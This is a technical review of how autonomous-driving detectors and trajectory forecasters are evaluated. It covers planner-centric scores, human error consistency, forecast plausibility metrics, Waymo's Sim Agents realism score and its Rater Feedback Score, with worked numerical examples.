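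### Which planner, and what the change costs

A PKL score grades a detector in combination with one planner. Storms, Mori and Peters (2023) object in *SURE-Val* that the score is therefore valid only for that planner. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), whose team included two of PKL's inventors, point out in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* that the planner isn't given the car's route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right.

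Guo and colleagues rescored all the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL and mAP ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47, so the choice of score matters most when comparing good detectors. At night, one leading entry's mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.39, yet its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. The researchers suggest that emptier streets made planning easier. Average PKL therefore depends on the difficulty of the scenes as well as the quality of the detector, and a fair comparison must use the same scenes for every detector.

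In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much the planner affects which perception errors matter. Their method places a hypothetical object at one location after another and records where it would change the planner's action. The car then processes only those places, and the detections that led to its current action, at high resolution. They tested a braking controller that follows a curved path on frames from Argoverse 2. It took the same action as with full high-resolution processing in 97.5% of frames when the regions were chosen for that controller, and in 94.6% when they were chosen for a controller that assumes a straight path.

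They also describe a problem with grading objects one at a time. If two cars ahead each require hard braking, missing only one of them doesn't change the action, so neither seems to matter. But if the model misses both, the car could keep driving.

Storms and colleagues reduce the reliance on one car's planner by using a motion predictor as a stand-in for human driving. They delete the objects that a rule classes as irrelevant and test whether the predictor's errors change across a large dataset. A deliberately bad rule, which deleted every vehicle within two metres of the line straight ahead, removed only 5% of objects but measurably changed the errors. Their own rule removed 10% without measurably changing them. The conclusion depends on how well the predictor imitates people.

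A more basic objection is that the size of a change in plan doesn't show how much harm it could do. In the simplified case above, suppose the road is empty and the detector reports a pedestrian. The two distributions swap places and PKL is again 1.76, so a needless stop counts the same as driving at someone. Braking for objects that aren't there carries its own risks, but few people would consider the two errors equally bad. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, contrast a long detour around a phantom cone with a slight swerve that hits a real one.

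They propose scoring the effect on the planner's costs instead. In their example, a car two metres wide is driving down the middle of a road, and a cone stands two to three metres to the left of centre. The detector places the cone within a metre of the centre, in the car's way. The planner assigns a cost of 10 points to hitting a cone and 5 to an emergency stop. Driving on is actually better by 5 points, but the detected position makes stopping look better by 5, so the car stops unnecessarily. If the detector had placed the cone two to three metres to the right, the position error would have been larger but harmless, because driving on would still have been better by 5. The method requires a planner with explicit costs, which someone has to set.

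In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested whether scores of this general kind predict driving performance. They put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 routes with each one. Their planner-centric score, unlike PKL, was the average displacement error between the path planned from the true objects and the path planned from the detections. The driving score in the table combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

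| Score from recorded data | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Displacement between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |

The correlations are absolute values. With only 16 detectors, the differences in the first column are too small to support firm conclusions, but the planner-centric score was clearly worse at predicting collisions. A version of average precision that gave more weight to nearby objects had a correlation of 0.955 with collisions, although it predicted the driving score less well. Half the detectors were copies saved midway through training, which probably widened the range of quality and made every score look more predictive than it would be among strong detectors. All 16 were also paired with the same planner, so the ranking of the scores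 might change with another. The experiment is a good reason to report a conventional score alongside a planner-centric one.

### Grading consequences without a planner

A team that has no planner yet, or that supplies detectors for several, can estimate how hard the car would have to brake. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the method of Kaul and colleagues reduces to

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

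where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, $R$ is the distance to it and $t_r$ is the car's reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second needs to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared from 50 metres away, and at about 7.3 from 20 metres. Kaul and colleagues class anything below 2 as safe and above 6 as imminent danger. They give each missed object the highest value it reaches while the detector is missing it, and score phantoms separately by the speed the car would lose over time.

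They applied these scores, and one for steering, to three detection systems on two datasets. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The remaining errors included many false alarms, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars that the braking score marked as critical on nuScenes were outside the car's path. The researchers recommend using the scores to find errors worth inspecting, not to certify safety.

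### Whether people make the same errors

None of these scores shows whether a person would have made the same mistake. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures this with error consistency. A person and a model classify the same images, and the researchers record only whether each answer is right or wrong. Observed agreement, $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$, is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong.

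Two accurate observers agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement to expect by chance is

$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters, corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

A kappa of 0 means that the person and the model agree no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images. If each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If they agree on 90% of the images, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/0.18$, or about 0.44. Out of 1,000 images, each would then get 100 wrong, and they would share 50 of those errors, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

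Kappa can't reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy. If a person is right 95% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, their kappa is at most 0.64, even if the model fails on every image that the person gets wrong. Kappa also counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, such as when a person takes a mannequin for a pedestrian and the model takes it for a traffic cone.

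Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time. One test used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a common network. More accurate networks were no more consistent with people on these images. The networks were highly consistent with each other, even when their designs differed, so an error shared by several models is poor evidence that people would make it too.

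### Agreement between people as the ceiling

The kappa of 0.331 between people is the benchmark for models, because two people who look at the same images don't make all the same errors. A model with a kappa of 0.3 on this test would be almost as consistent with people as they are with each other, though its score would look poor without that comparison.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* by dividing each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. They used existing data on people identifying objects in images distorted by, for example, blur, noise or low contrast, with four participants for each type and strength of distortion. Different distortions at the same setting aren't equally hard for people, so they grouped the conditions by how far human accuracy fell.

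People agreed with each other about which images were hard more than they agreed with almost any model, and overall no model came close to the level of agreement between people. Models trained on images paired with text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, a newer design, under mild distortion but less so under severe distortion. Transformers were often more accurate under normal conditions, so accuracy again did not guarantee human-like errors. Under the most extreme distortions people were only guessing, so their agreement collapsed and comparing them with models became meaningless. The image-text models tested, CLIP and BLIP, date from 2021 and 2022, and newer ones may be closer to people.

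The kappa between two people is a practical ceiling, but a model can exceed it. Suppose everyone misses the same 50 images out of 1,000, and each person also misses 50 others through lapses of attention. Kappa between two people is then about 0.47. A model that misses only the 50 hard images has a kappa of about 0.64 with each person, because it makes the errors people share without adding random ones. A kappa above the ceiling can therefore simply mean that the model is more consistent than any one person.

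### What is known from driving data

Both studies of error consistency used images of objects such as cats and chairs. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. A driver watches a moving scene, knows what to expect on a road, and has to find pedestrians as well as recognise them. We can't tell from these results how often people and a driving model's detector would miss the same pedestrian.

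The nearest evidence from driving is about how closely people agree when drawing boxes around objects. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 experienced labellers relabelled five recordings from Waymo's public dataset, three times each. Their boxes overlapped by only about 81% in three dimensions, because lidar often captures just one side of a vehicle. Sliding a correctly sized box almost half a metre forward on a 4.5-metre car would reduce the overlap to about 81%.

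Detectors have already passed this human benchmark. In *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023), a detector matched Waymo's official boxes better than human relabellers did, by 5.79 points of average precision under a strict overlap requirement. *DetZero* (2023) reports a similar result and explains that the relabellers worked from single frames, while the official labels drew on several. The detectors ran offline and could use long stretches of the recording, so they had more information than the relabellers.

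Agreement between people therefore limits how closely a model can be expected to resemble them, given the same information, but it doesn't limit the model's accuracy. These box studies also measure a different kind of agreement from kappa, since two labellers can place a car's edges half a metre apart without either missing the car.

A driving version of the test could show licensed drivers and the detector the same clips, stopped at the same moment, and ask both whether there is a pedestrian in a marked area. The choice of clips would affect the result. Suppose a person and a detector each make 100 errors in 1,000 difficult clips and share only the 10 expected by chance, giving a kappa of zero. Adding 9,000 easy clips that both get right raises kappa to 0.09, higher than the kappa between ResNet-50 and people, although their errors on the difficult clips still overlap only as much as chance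 predicts. Evaluators should group clips by difficulty, as Xu and colleagues did, and calculate the agreement between people on the same clips.

### Choosing between the two

Planner-centric scoring measures whether a perception error affects how the car drives, while error consistency measures whether people make the same error. An error can do badly on one measure and well on the other. Many drivers would fail to see a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road, but that error could kill her. Mistaking something in the far corner of a car park for a boat is an error few people would make, but it has no effect on the car's path.

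Consequences are the better guide for choosing which detector to put in a car. The evaluator should use the planner that the car will run, or the braking estimate if there isn't one yet, and check the ranking in closed-loop tests. Error consistency is unsuitable for this choice because fixing an error can lower it. If engineers gave the model with 100 errors a sensor that eliminated the 50 it shares with a person, perhaps by detecting pedestrians in the dark, kappa would fall from 0.44 to −0.07. The model would be strictly better, but anyone who used kappa as a target would reject it.

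Error consistency is the right choice when someone has to anticipate the detector's failures, such as a safety driver deciding where to pay most attention. It is also useful for diagnosis, since frequent errors on images that people find easy suggest that the model relies on different visual cues from those people use. Separate tests with people are needed to find out whether shared errors make them trust a car more appropriately.

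An evaluator who wants to know both how serious an error is and whether people share it can first use the planner or the braking estimate to find the few errors with serious consequences, then show those scenes to a group of drivers without the detector's output. The drivers have only a few scenes to review, and the process identifies the errors that are both dangerous and hard for a supervisor to foresee.

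## Testing whether forecasts are plausible as well as close

A car can detect every object correctly and still predict wrongly what those objects will do next. Forecasts are harder to grade than detections because a recording contains only one of the futures that could have followed. Average displacement error (ADE) measures how close a forecast came to the recorded future, but not whether anyone would drive the way it predicts.

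### Passing a parked van

Suppose a self-driving car has to forecast what an oncoming car will do. The oncoming car is travelling at 5.6 metres per second, about 20 km/h, and a van is parked partly in its lane, 13 metres ahead of its front bumper. The oncoming driver could reasonably pull out now or let the self-driving car through first. In the recording, the driver pulls out, keeps a steady speed and passes the van with 0.8 metres to spare.

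One model forecasts the right speed but too little steering, so in its forecast the car clips the van. Another forecasts that the driver brakes gently, at 1.4 metres per second squared, and stops 1.8 metres behind the van. The table gives each forecast's distance, in metres, from the recorded path.

| Forecast | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the van | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
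| Waits behind it | 0.7 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 11.2 | 16.8 | 22.4 | 10.0 |

The forecast of a crash has one-tenth the average displacement error (ADE) of the forecast that the driver waits behind the parked van. An informed observer would accept only the forecast of waiting, since drivers wait behind parked vans every day and hardly ever steer into them.

The large error still reflects a real problem. If the self-driving car relied on the forecast that the other driver would wait, it might drive into the space that driver was about to enter. A planner needs both plausible futures, passing and waiting, with a sensible probability for each.

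### One lucky guess among six

Scoring only the closest of several forecasts, as minADE does, gives a model more chances to score well by luck. Suppose each forecast has an independent 20% chance of coming within a metre of the recorded path. If the model makes six forecasts, the chance that at least one comes that close rises to $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%, even though the individual forecasts are no better.

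At the parked van, one model might produce five paths that hit the van and one that passes it 0.1 metres from the recorded path. Another might produce six sensible paths, some passing and some waiting, with the closest 0.5 metres from the recorded path. The first model scores better because the five paths that hit the van don't affect its score.

Some scores do penalise bad extra guesses. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) compares the main types. Distance scores such as minFDE use only the closest forecast's error at the final moment. Waymo's main forecasting score, soft mAP, adapts average precision from object detection. The most confident forecast that ends inside a window around the road user's actual final position counts as a hit, further forecasts inside the window are ignored, and those that end outside it count as false alarms.

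A model can improve its distance score by clustering its forecasts around the most likely outcome, so that one lands very close. But a second forecast in the same window adds nothing to the soft mAP score, so a model should spread its forecasts out to do well on that measure.

Knoche and colleagues demonstrated the conflict with a single trained model that outputs a probability distribution over future positions. They drew samples from the distribution and selected six forecasts in two ways. One method minimised the average distance from each sample to the nearest forecast. The other repeatedly picked the endpoint that would count as a hit for the most samples not yet covered.

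| Six forecasts selected for | minFDE | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Road users with no forecast in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.03 m | 0.16 | 12.0% |
| Coverage | 1.33 m | 0.50 | 9.0% |

Both rows used the same model, so a difference between two models on a leaderboard may only reflect how each selects its six paths. The researchers propose training models to produce accurate probabilities and selecting paths in a separate step, which can also expose poor probabilities. When they used the probabilities of an existing model, QCNet, to select forecasts for distance, the error of one version rose from 1.34 to 2.96 metres. They attribute this to how QCNet represents uncertainty on bends.

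A model with good probabilities should rarely forecast a path into a parked van, but these scores would not reveal the exceptions because they measure only where a path ends. Argoverse 2 counts a forecast as a hit if it ends within two metres of the recorded position. The forecast that clips the van is therefore a hit, because it ends 1.2 metres away, while the forecast that waits is a miss at 22.4 metres.

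### Low error and bad driving

Researchers have known for years that a model can do well on recordings but drive badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a car through a simulated town while a separate program controlled the speed. They measured each model's steering error on recorded data at several stages of training, then let it drive 25 trips in closed loop. The table shows the absolute correlation between different open-loop errors and the share of trips completed in an unfamiliar town.

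| Error on recorded data | Recordings used | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error | Forward camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
| Squared steering error | Forward and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Forward camera | 0.65 |

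In closed loop, a car soon strays from the ideal line. Side cameras and steering disturbances help because they show how the road looks when that happens.

Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The crashing model's predictions included a brief, large error in a turn, which hardly affected its average. The exact figures may not apply to current models, because these were small networks that steered from a single image, and the correlations cover only the half of the models with the lowest open-loop error.

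Forecasts affect driving indirectly, through the planner that uses them. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) connected three forecasting models in turn to the same planner, ran it through 9,059 scenes, and rated the driving on safety, comfort and efficiency. For all three models, driving tended to be worse in scenes where the forecasts had lower average displacement error (ADE), with positive correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 between ADE and driving quality.

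They propose a score that depends on the scene. A neural network estimates the probability $P_c$ that the scene is critical, meaning that a collision is likely. The score is then

$$S = P_c\,D - (1-P_c)\,E$$

where $E$ is the ADE and $D$ measures how widely the forecasts spread. In a critical scene, the score rewards a model for covering many possible movements, and in a quiet one it mostly rewards accuracy. Suppose two models both have an ADE of 2 metres, but one has a spread of 0.346 and the other 0.056. When $P_c$ is 0.91, they score 0.13 and −0.13. When $P_c$ is 0.12, they score −1.72 and −1.75, so the difference in spread hardly matters.

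The new score correlated with driving quality in the right direction for all three models, but only weakly (0.18 to 0.27). Spread alone correlated inconsistently, at about −0.59 for two models and +0.61 for the third. Spread also doesn't measure plausibility, so forecasts that fan out across the van and the pavement would get a high $D$.

The negative correlations for ADE also need careful interpretation, because Da and colleagues calculated them across scenes for one forecasting model at a time, which mixes forecast quality with differences between the scenes. Fast, open roads, for example, could produce both larger errors and quicker trips. The result shows that ADE is a poor guide to which scenes a car will drive well, but not that installing a model with a higher ADE would improve the driving.

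### Testing for particular behaviours

Another approach is to choose something that human drivers recognisably do and check whether the forecasts do it as well. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, tried this with recordings from two American highways, US101 and the more congested I-80. They tested three models that forecast five seconds ahead:

- CSP-LSTM, a neural network that uses the recent paths of a car and its neighbours.
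- IPBT, which combines candidate paths from a map and revises them when they would collide.
- BIP-KM, which infers where each driver is heading and ignores the surrounding traffic.

Their root mean square errors, which give extra weight to large misses, were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres at five seconds.

The first behaviour was merging order. If a highway car and a car on the slip road are heading for the same merging point, the one with a clear lead should pass it first. The researchers calculated the merging car's lead from each car's distance $d$ and speed $v$:

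$$T = \frac{d_{\text{highway}}}{v_{\text{highway}}} - \frac{d_{\text{merging}}}{v_{\text{merging}}}$$

If the highway car is 60 metres away at 20 metres per second and the merging car is 30 metres away at 15 metres per second, the merging car would arrive one second earlier. The second behaviour was the courtesy lane change, in which a highway driver moves over to let someone in. The third was moving to a faster lane to avoid a slower car ahead. The researchers also counted how often a forecast brought a car within 0.3 metres of another vehicle.

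| Behaviour | Measure | Recorded drivers | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging order | Which car passes first, given the lead $T$ | The car with a clear lead passes first | All three models match almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99) |
| Courtesy lane change | Frequency of lane changes when the cars would arrive within a second of each other, compared with other times | A significant difference on US101, five seconds before the merge, and none on I-80 | No model reproduces the US101 difference |
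| Moving to a faster lane | Frequency of lane changes, given the time until the car would hit the one ahead | More frequent on US101 when that time is short, and steady on I-80 | CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM do fairly well on US101, and all three struggle on I-80 beyond one second |
| Keeping clear of others | Share of interactions within 0.3 metres | Rare | Generally more common than among the recorded drivers |

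BIP-KM matched the merging order even though it ignores other cars. Matching the order therefore shows that a model projects speeds well enough to work out which car arrives first, but not that it captures how drivers negotiate a merge.

The courtesy lane change is a better test of that, and CSP-LSTM, the model with the lowest error, predicted the fewest lane changes near merges. One possible reason is that a model that can't tell which drivers will change lanes gets a lower distance error by predicting that none will. Suppose 10% of drivers move over by one lane, or 3.5 metres. A model that always predicts staying in lane has an average sideways error of 0.35 metres. A model that predicts lane changes at the correct 10% rate, but for drivers picked at random, is wrong in 18% of cases, for an average error of 0.63 metres.

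The evidence for the courtesy lane change itself is weak. The researchers compared five time windows on each of two highways, and only one of the ten comparisons was significant (p = 0.037), which could easily happen by chance.

The tests also used only each model's most likely path. If a model assigns every driver in a group a 30% chance of changing lanes, and 30% of them do, its probabilities are right, but its most likely path never includes a lane change. Adding up the probabilities across all of a model's forecasts would be fairer, and would also reveal the implausible extra forecasts that minADE ignores. For example, if five forecasts hit the parked van and each has a 15% probability, the model assigns a 75% chance to a crash.

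The count of close approaches has a different weakness, because Srinivasan and colleagues placed one forecast car among vehicles that followed their recorded paths and could not make room for it.

### Asking people to compare videos

People watching traffic may notice problems that a behavioural test misses because its designers didn't think of them. In *PiP*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2020) built a model that forecasts how surrounding traffic will respond to each plan a car is considering. They showed 25 people 20 pairs of eight-second videos. Both videos in a pair began with the same three seconds of recorded highway traffic. One continued with the recording, while in the other the car followed a different plan and the model generated the movements of the vehicles around it. Participants had to pick the video in which the surrounding vehicles behaved unreasonably or against common sense.

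They picked the forecast in 261 of 500 answers, or 52.2%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so at first sight the forecasts look almost as reasonable as real traffic.

The average could still hide some absurd forecasts. If everyone spotted one obviously wrong forecast among the 20 and guessed on the other 19 pairs, the expected average would be 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on every pair. Yet a model that produced nonsense in one scene out of 20 would be alarming on the road. Reporting the answers for each pair would show whether people had consistently spotted particular forecasts.

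A result near 50% can also mean that the participants weren't paying attention or couldn't see enough. Adding a few deliberately bad forecasts, such as a car driving through another, would show whether they could detect a problem. Song and colleagues point out that, conversely, the real video may have been easier to identify because the car in the simulated videos followed a fixed plan, whereas the recorded driver kept adjusting.

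In a newer study, *ReactDrive*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a driving world model, which generates video of what a car's camera would see if the car made a given manoeuvre. The model first estimates how nearby vehicles will respond, then uses those estimates to guide the video. Participants compared its videos with those of five other generators, without knowing which model had made each video. The two videos in each pair started from the same scene and used the same manoeuvre.

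| Question | Pairs in which people preferred ReactDrive, out of 623 |
|---|---|
| How other road users react | 598 (96.0%) |
| How well the car carries out the manoeuvre | 540 (86.7%) |
| Visual quality | 572 (91.8%) |
| Overall | 611 (98.1%) |

Better-looking video may have influenced the judgements about reactions, but it can't explain all of them, because in at least 26 pairs people preferred ReactDrive's reactions without preferring its visual quality. The paper combines the results for all five competitors, so the margin over the strongest one is unclear. If each competitor appeared in about the same number of pairs, ReactDrive would have won at least 80% of its pairs against each of them.

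None of the comparisons could include a real recording, because the recorded driver never made the manoeuvres. The study therefore shows that people found ReactDrive's traffic more plausible than its competitors' traffic. It doesn't show whether they would find it plausible compared with real driving, which the PiP study tried to measure.

Automatic image-quality scores are a poor substitute for these judgements. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of their model without the part that estimates other vehicles' responses. This version scored slightly better than the full model on a common measure of image realism (23.47 against 23.64, where lower is better). But 0.45% of its frames had a potential collision, compared with 0.26% for the full model.

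### Realism scores in the Sim Agents Challenge

People can't watch every scene in a large benchmark, so developers also want an automatic measure of realism. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, launched in 2023, scores the realism of models that control simulated road users. Closed-loop tests need these models so that the traffic reacts to the car. Daphne Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* explains how the score works and where it fails.

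The model simulates each scene 32 times. For each road user, the scoring program collects features such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object, and builds a histogram of each feature from all 32 runs. It uses the histograms to look up how probable that road user's recorded values are. The final score is a weighted average of nine such measures. Collisions and leaving the road account for 25% each, and features of the motion, such as speed, account for 20%.

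This approach has an advantage over ADE. A simulated driver who pulls out two seconds later than the recorded one can still score well if their range of speeds and distances is realistic.

The histograms also make the score hard to interpret. Suppose a recorded car spends half its time at 8 to 9 metres per second and half at 9 to 10. A model that copies it perfectly in all 32 runs puts half its histogram in each range, so the recorded speed at any moment has a probability of only 0.5. Cornelisse found that perfect copies of the recordings scored 0.82 overall on a set of scenes without collisions or departures from the road, while random driving scored 0.45. On those scenes, a score of 0.75 is therefore only 0.07 below that of a perfect copy.

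Because each histogram combines all the moments in a run, the score doesn't depend on when things happen. A driver who brakes for a junction and one who brakes just as hard after crossing it can have the same histograms of speed and acceleration.

Collisions count only once per run, so the score reflects how many runs contain a collision but not how bad any run is. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 runs in the perfect copies, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, losing the full 25% weight given to collisions. Adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed the score.

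Her strongest objection is that models score higher for reproducing errors in the data. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors, such as boxes drawn slightly too large, since the dataset shows ordinary driving. A model that copied every recorded path but never collided or left the road scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The leaderboard uses different scenes, so the rank is only a rough guide, and the 0.82 for perfect copies also comes from a different set.

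Whether a flawless driver should lose points depends on what the score is for. A simulator with only perfect drivers would be a poor place to test a car, because the car would never meet anyone who made a mistake. Cornelisse acknowledges that the challenge's organisers present it as a test of how well models match recorded traffic, not of whether a model is fit to drive. If the recorded collisions were real, a realistic simulator should include collisions at about the same rate. But reproducing collisions that are only labelling errors doesn't make a simulator more realistic or help show whether a model is fit to drive.

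She recommends setting separate requirements for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and measuring realism by how drivers coordinate, such as which gaps they accept and when they yield. This would combine the broad coverage of the challenge with the kind of behavioural test used on the highway recordings, but it would still treat the one recorded future as the reference for each scene.

### When the human recordings are biased

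Behavioural tests and realism scores both treat recorded traffic as the standard for human driving. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) question whether one of the most widely used datasets, which is also the source of the Sim Agents scenes, can serve as that standard. They conclude that it contains too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking.

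One likely cause is smoothing. Waymo's software estimates each vehicle's position at a given moment using sensor data from before and after it, which removes noise but can also flatten sudden movements. Suppose a driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second. Averaging over a one-second window would reduce the peak to 3, making emergency braking look fairly ordinary. Waymo's actual method is more complex and its details are proprietary, so outsiders cannot calculate how much braking it hides.

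The evidence about human drivers comes from queues at traffic lights, where Zhang and colleagues measured the time between one car and the next crossing the line after the light turned green. In the Waymo data, the second car crossed 2.89 seconds after the first on average, compared with 2.31 seconds in a 2005 study of three American junctions. The sixth car crossed 2.21 seconds after the fifth, compared with 1.86 seconds in the earlier study. The gaps were significantly longer in the Waymo data at every position they compared.

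However, the researchers also filmed traffic in Phoenix from a helicopter in 2023, and the gaps between human-driven cars there did not differ significantly from those in the Waymo data. The Phoenix sample had only 110 gaps, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Alternatively, drivers may have become slower to set off since 2005, in which case the Waymo data would be accurate.

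The evidence on braking and lane changes comes from a comparison of 38 stops and 13 lane changes by robotaxis in Phoenix with similar manoeuvres in the Waymo data. The Phoenix manoeuvres differed from those in the dataset more than the dataset's own examples differed from one another. But the Waymo recordings date from before 2021, and the driving software had changed by 2023. The cities and measurement methods also differed. This comparison alone can't establish that the dataset understates how hard people brake, although the smoothing applies to human-driven cars too.

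If the bias extends to people, realistic models will get lower realism scores. A simulated driver who brakes as sharply as people do would produce a wider histogram than the smoothed recordings, leaving less probability for the recorded values. A model trained on the same data would learn to forecast gentle braking, and it would score well because the recordings it is tested against have the same fault. The error would show up only when a driver ahead of the car braked hard.

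Missing context also makes it hard to judge whether a forecast is plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of the traffic-signal states in the raw dataset are unknown or missing. Without those states, an evaluator often can't tell whether a forecast has a car running a red light, which a person at the junction would notice immediately.

Before using a dataset as the human standard, an evaluator can compare its braking and the gaps between vehicles with an independent source whose measurement error is known, such as overhead video of the same kind of road. Where the two disagree, the evaluator should have human observers judge forecasts of hard braking instead of automatically marking them down.

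## Scoring planned paths against human ratings

Evaluators can ask people to rate several possible paths, then score a model by the rating of the path closest to its own, instead of treating one recorded path as the correct answer. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score works this way. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) described the method in October 2025, but Waymo had already used the score and its dataset of 4,021 driving scenes in a contest earlier that year. The model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight on), then plans the car's path for the next five seconds. This is an open-loop test, so the car never drives the path.

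### Choosing the scenes and the moment

On an empty road almost any sensible model plans the same path, so Waymo used rules and a language model to search its driving logs for rare events. In a check on about 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30% of them, or roughly 0.03% of all the driving. *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, Waymo's page for the contest, gives a figure ten times smaller, but 0.03% is what these numbers work out to.

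The scenes fall into 11 types, including construction zones, cyclists, debris on the road and cars cutting in. Waymo released the human ratings for 479 validation scenes but keeps the ratings for 1,505 test scenes hidden so that developers cannot tune their models to them. The other 2,037 scenes are for training and have no ratings.

Labellers watch each 20-second scene in full and pick the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible to the cameras. They are also told to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for instance by braking. This makes the test easier than it looks, because the model receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, which may reveal what the car is about to do.

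### Rating three paths

A forecasting model generates up to 64 candidate paths from the critical moment. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. Raters choose three of these, at least one of which must be appropriate driving. The others show different behaviour that may be worse. Raters start each path at 10 points and deduct for faults.

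| What raters check | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Safety: collisions, near misses and other unsafe conditions | 2 |
| Legality: traffic law, including behaviour around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time: whether the car responds promptly | 2 |
| Braking: unnecessary, sudden or overcautious | 1 |
| Efficiency: hesitation, needless lane changes or overreaction | 1 |

Deductions add up, and raters may take off more points when a path has several faults. The best path in each scene scores at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

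A path that fails on all five counts loses 8 points, so a rating below 2 requires extra deductions. By the standard deductions alone, a path whose only fault is a collision loses 2 points and gets an 8, the same as a path that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. In practice a crash usually involves other faults, such as a late reaction, and raters can then deduct more. But raters deduct the same amount under the rubric for a near miss as for a collision, and an engineer can't tell from a rating of 8 whether the passenger, the police or a cyclist would object.

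Raters also know how the scene ends, because they can move through the recording and see how each path would have fitted with what other road users did next. Observers in the pedestrian dataset PSI did not know the ending when they gave their first judgement. Knowing it can lead raters to mark down a reasonable path. For example, if a path slows for a child at the kerb who stays there in the recording, a rater may deduct a point for unnecessary braking, although most people in the car would have wanted it to slow down.

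### Turning ratings into a score

A model's planned path rarely matches any of the three rated paths exactly, so the score depends on whether their positions are close enough at three and five seconds. Each rated path has a rectangular tolerance zone, which Waymo calls a trust region, around its position at each of those times. At full size, the zone extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards at three seconds. These distances grow to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. Waymo made the lengthwise tolerance generous because cameras measure depth imprecisely.

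The zones shrink at low speeds. If $v$ is the rated path's initial speed in metres per second, the tolerances are multiplied by

$$k(v) = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0.5,\; 0.5 + \frac{v - 1.4}{19.2}\right)\right)$$

This factor stays at 0.5 up to 1.4 metres per second, then rises steadily until it reaches 1 at 11 metres per second.

The table gives the resulting tolerances in metres.

| Initial speed | Sideways, 3 s | Lengthwise, 3 s | Sideways, 5 s | Lengthwise, 5 s |
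|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 5.4 |
| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

A planned path inside the zone gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls exponentially:

$$s = s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

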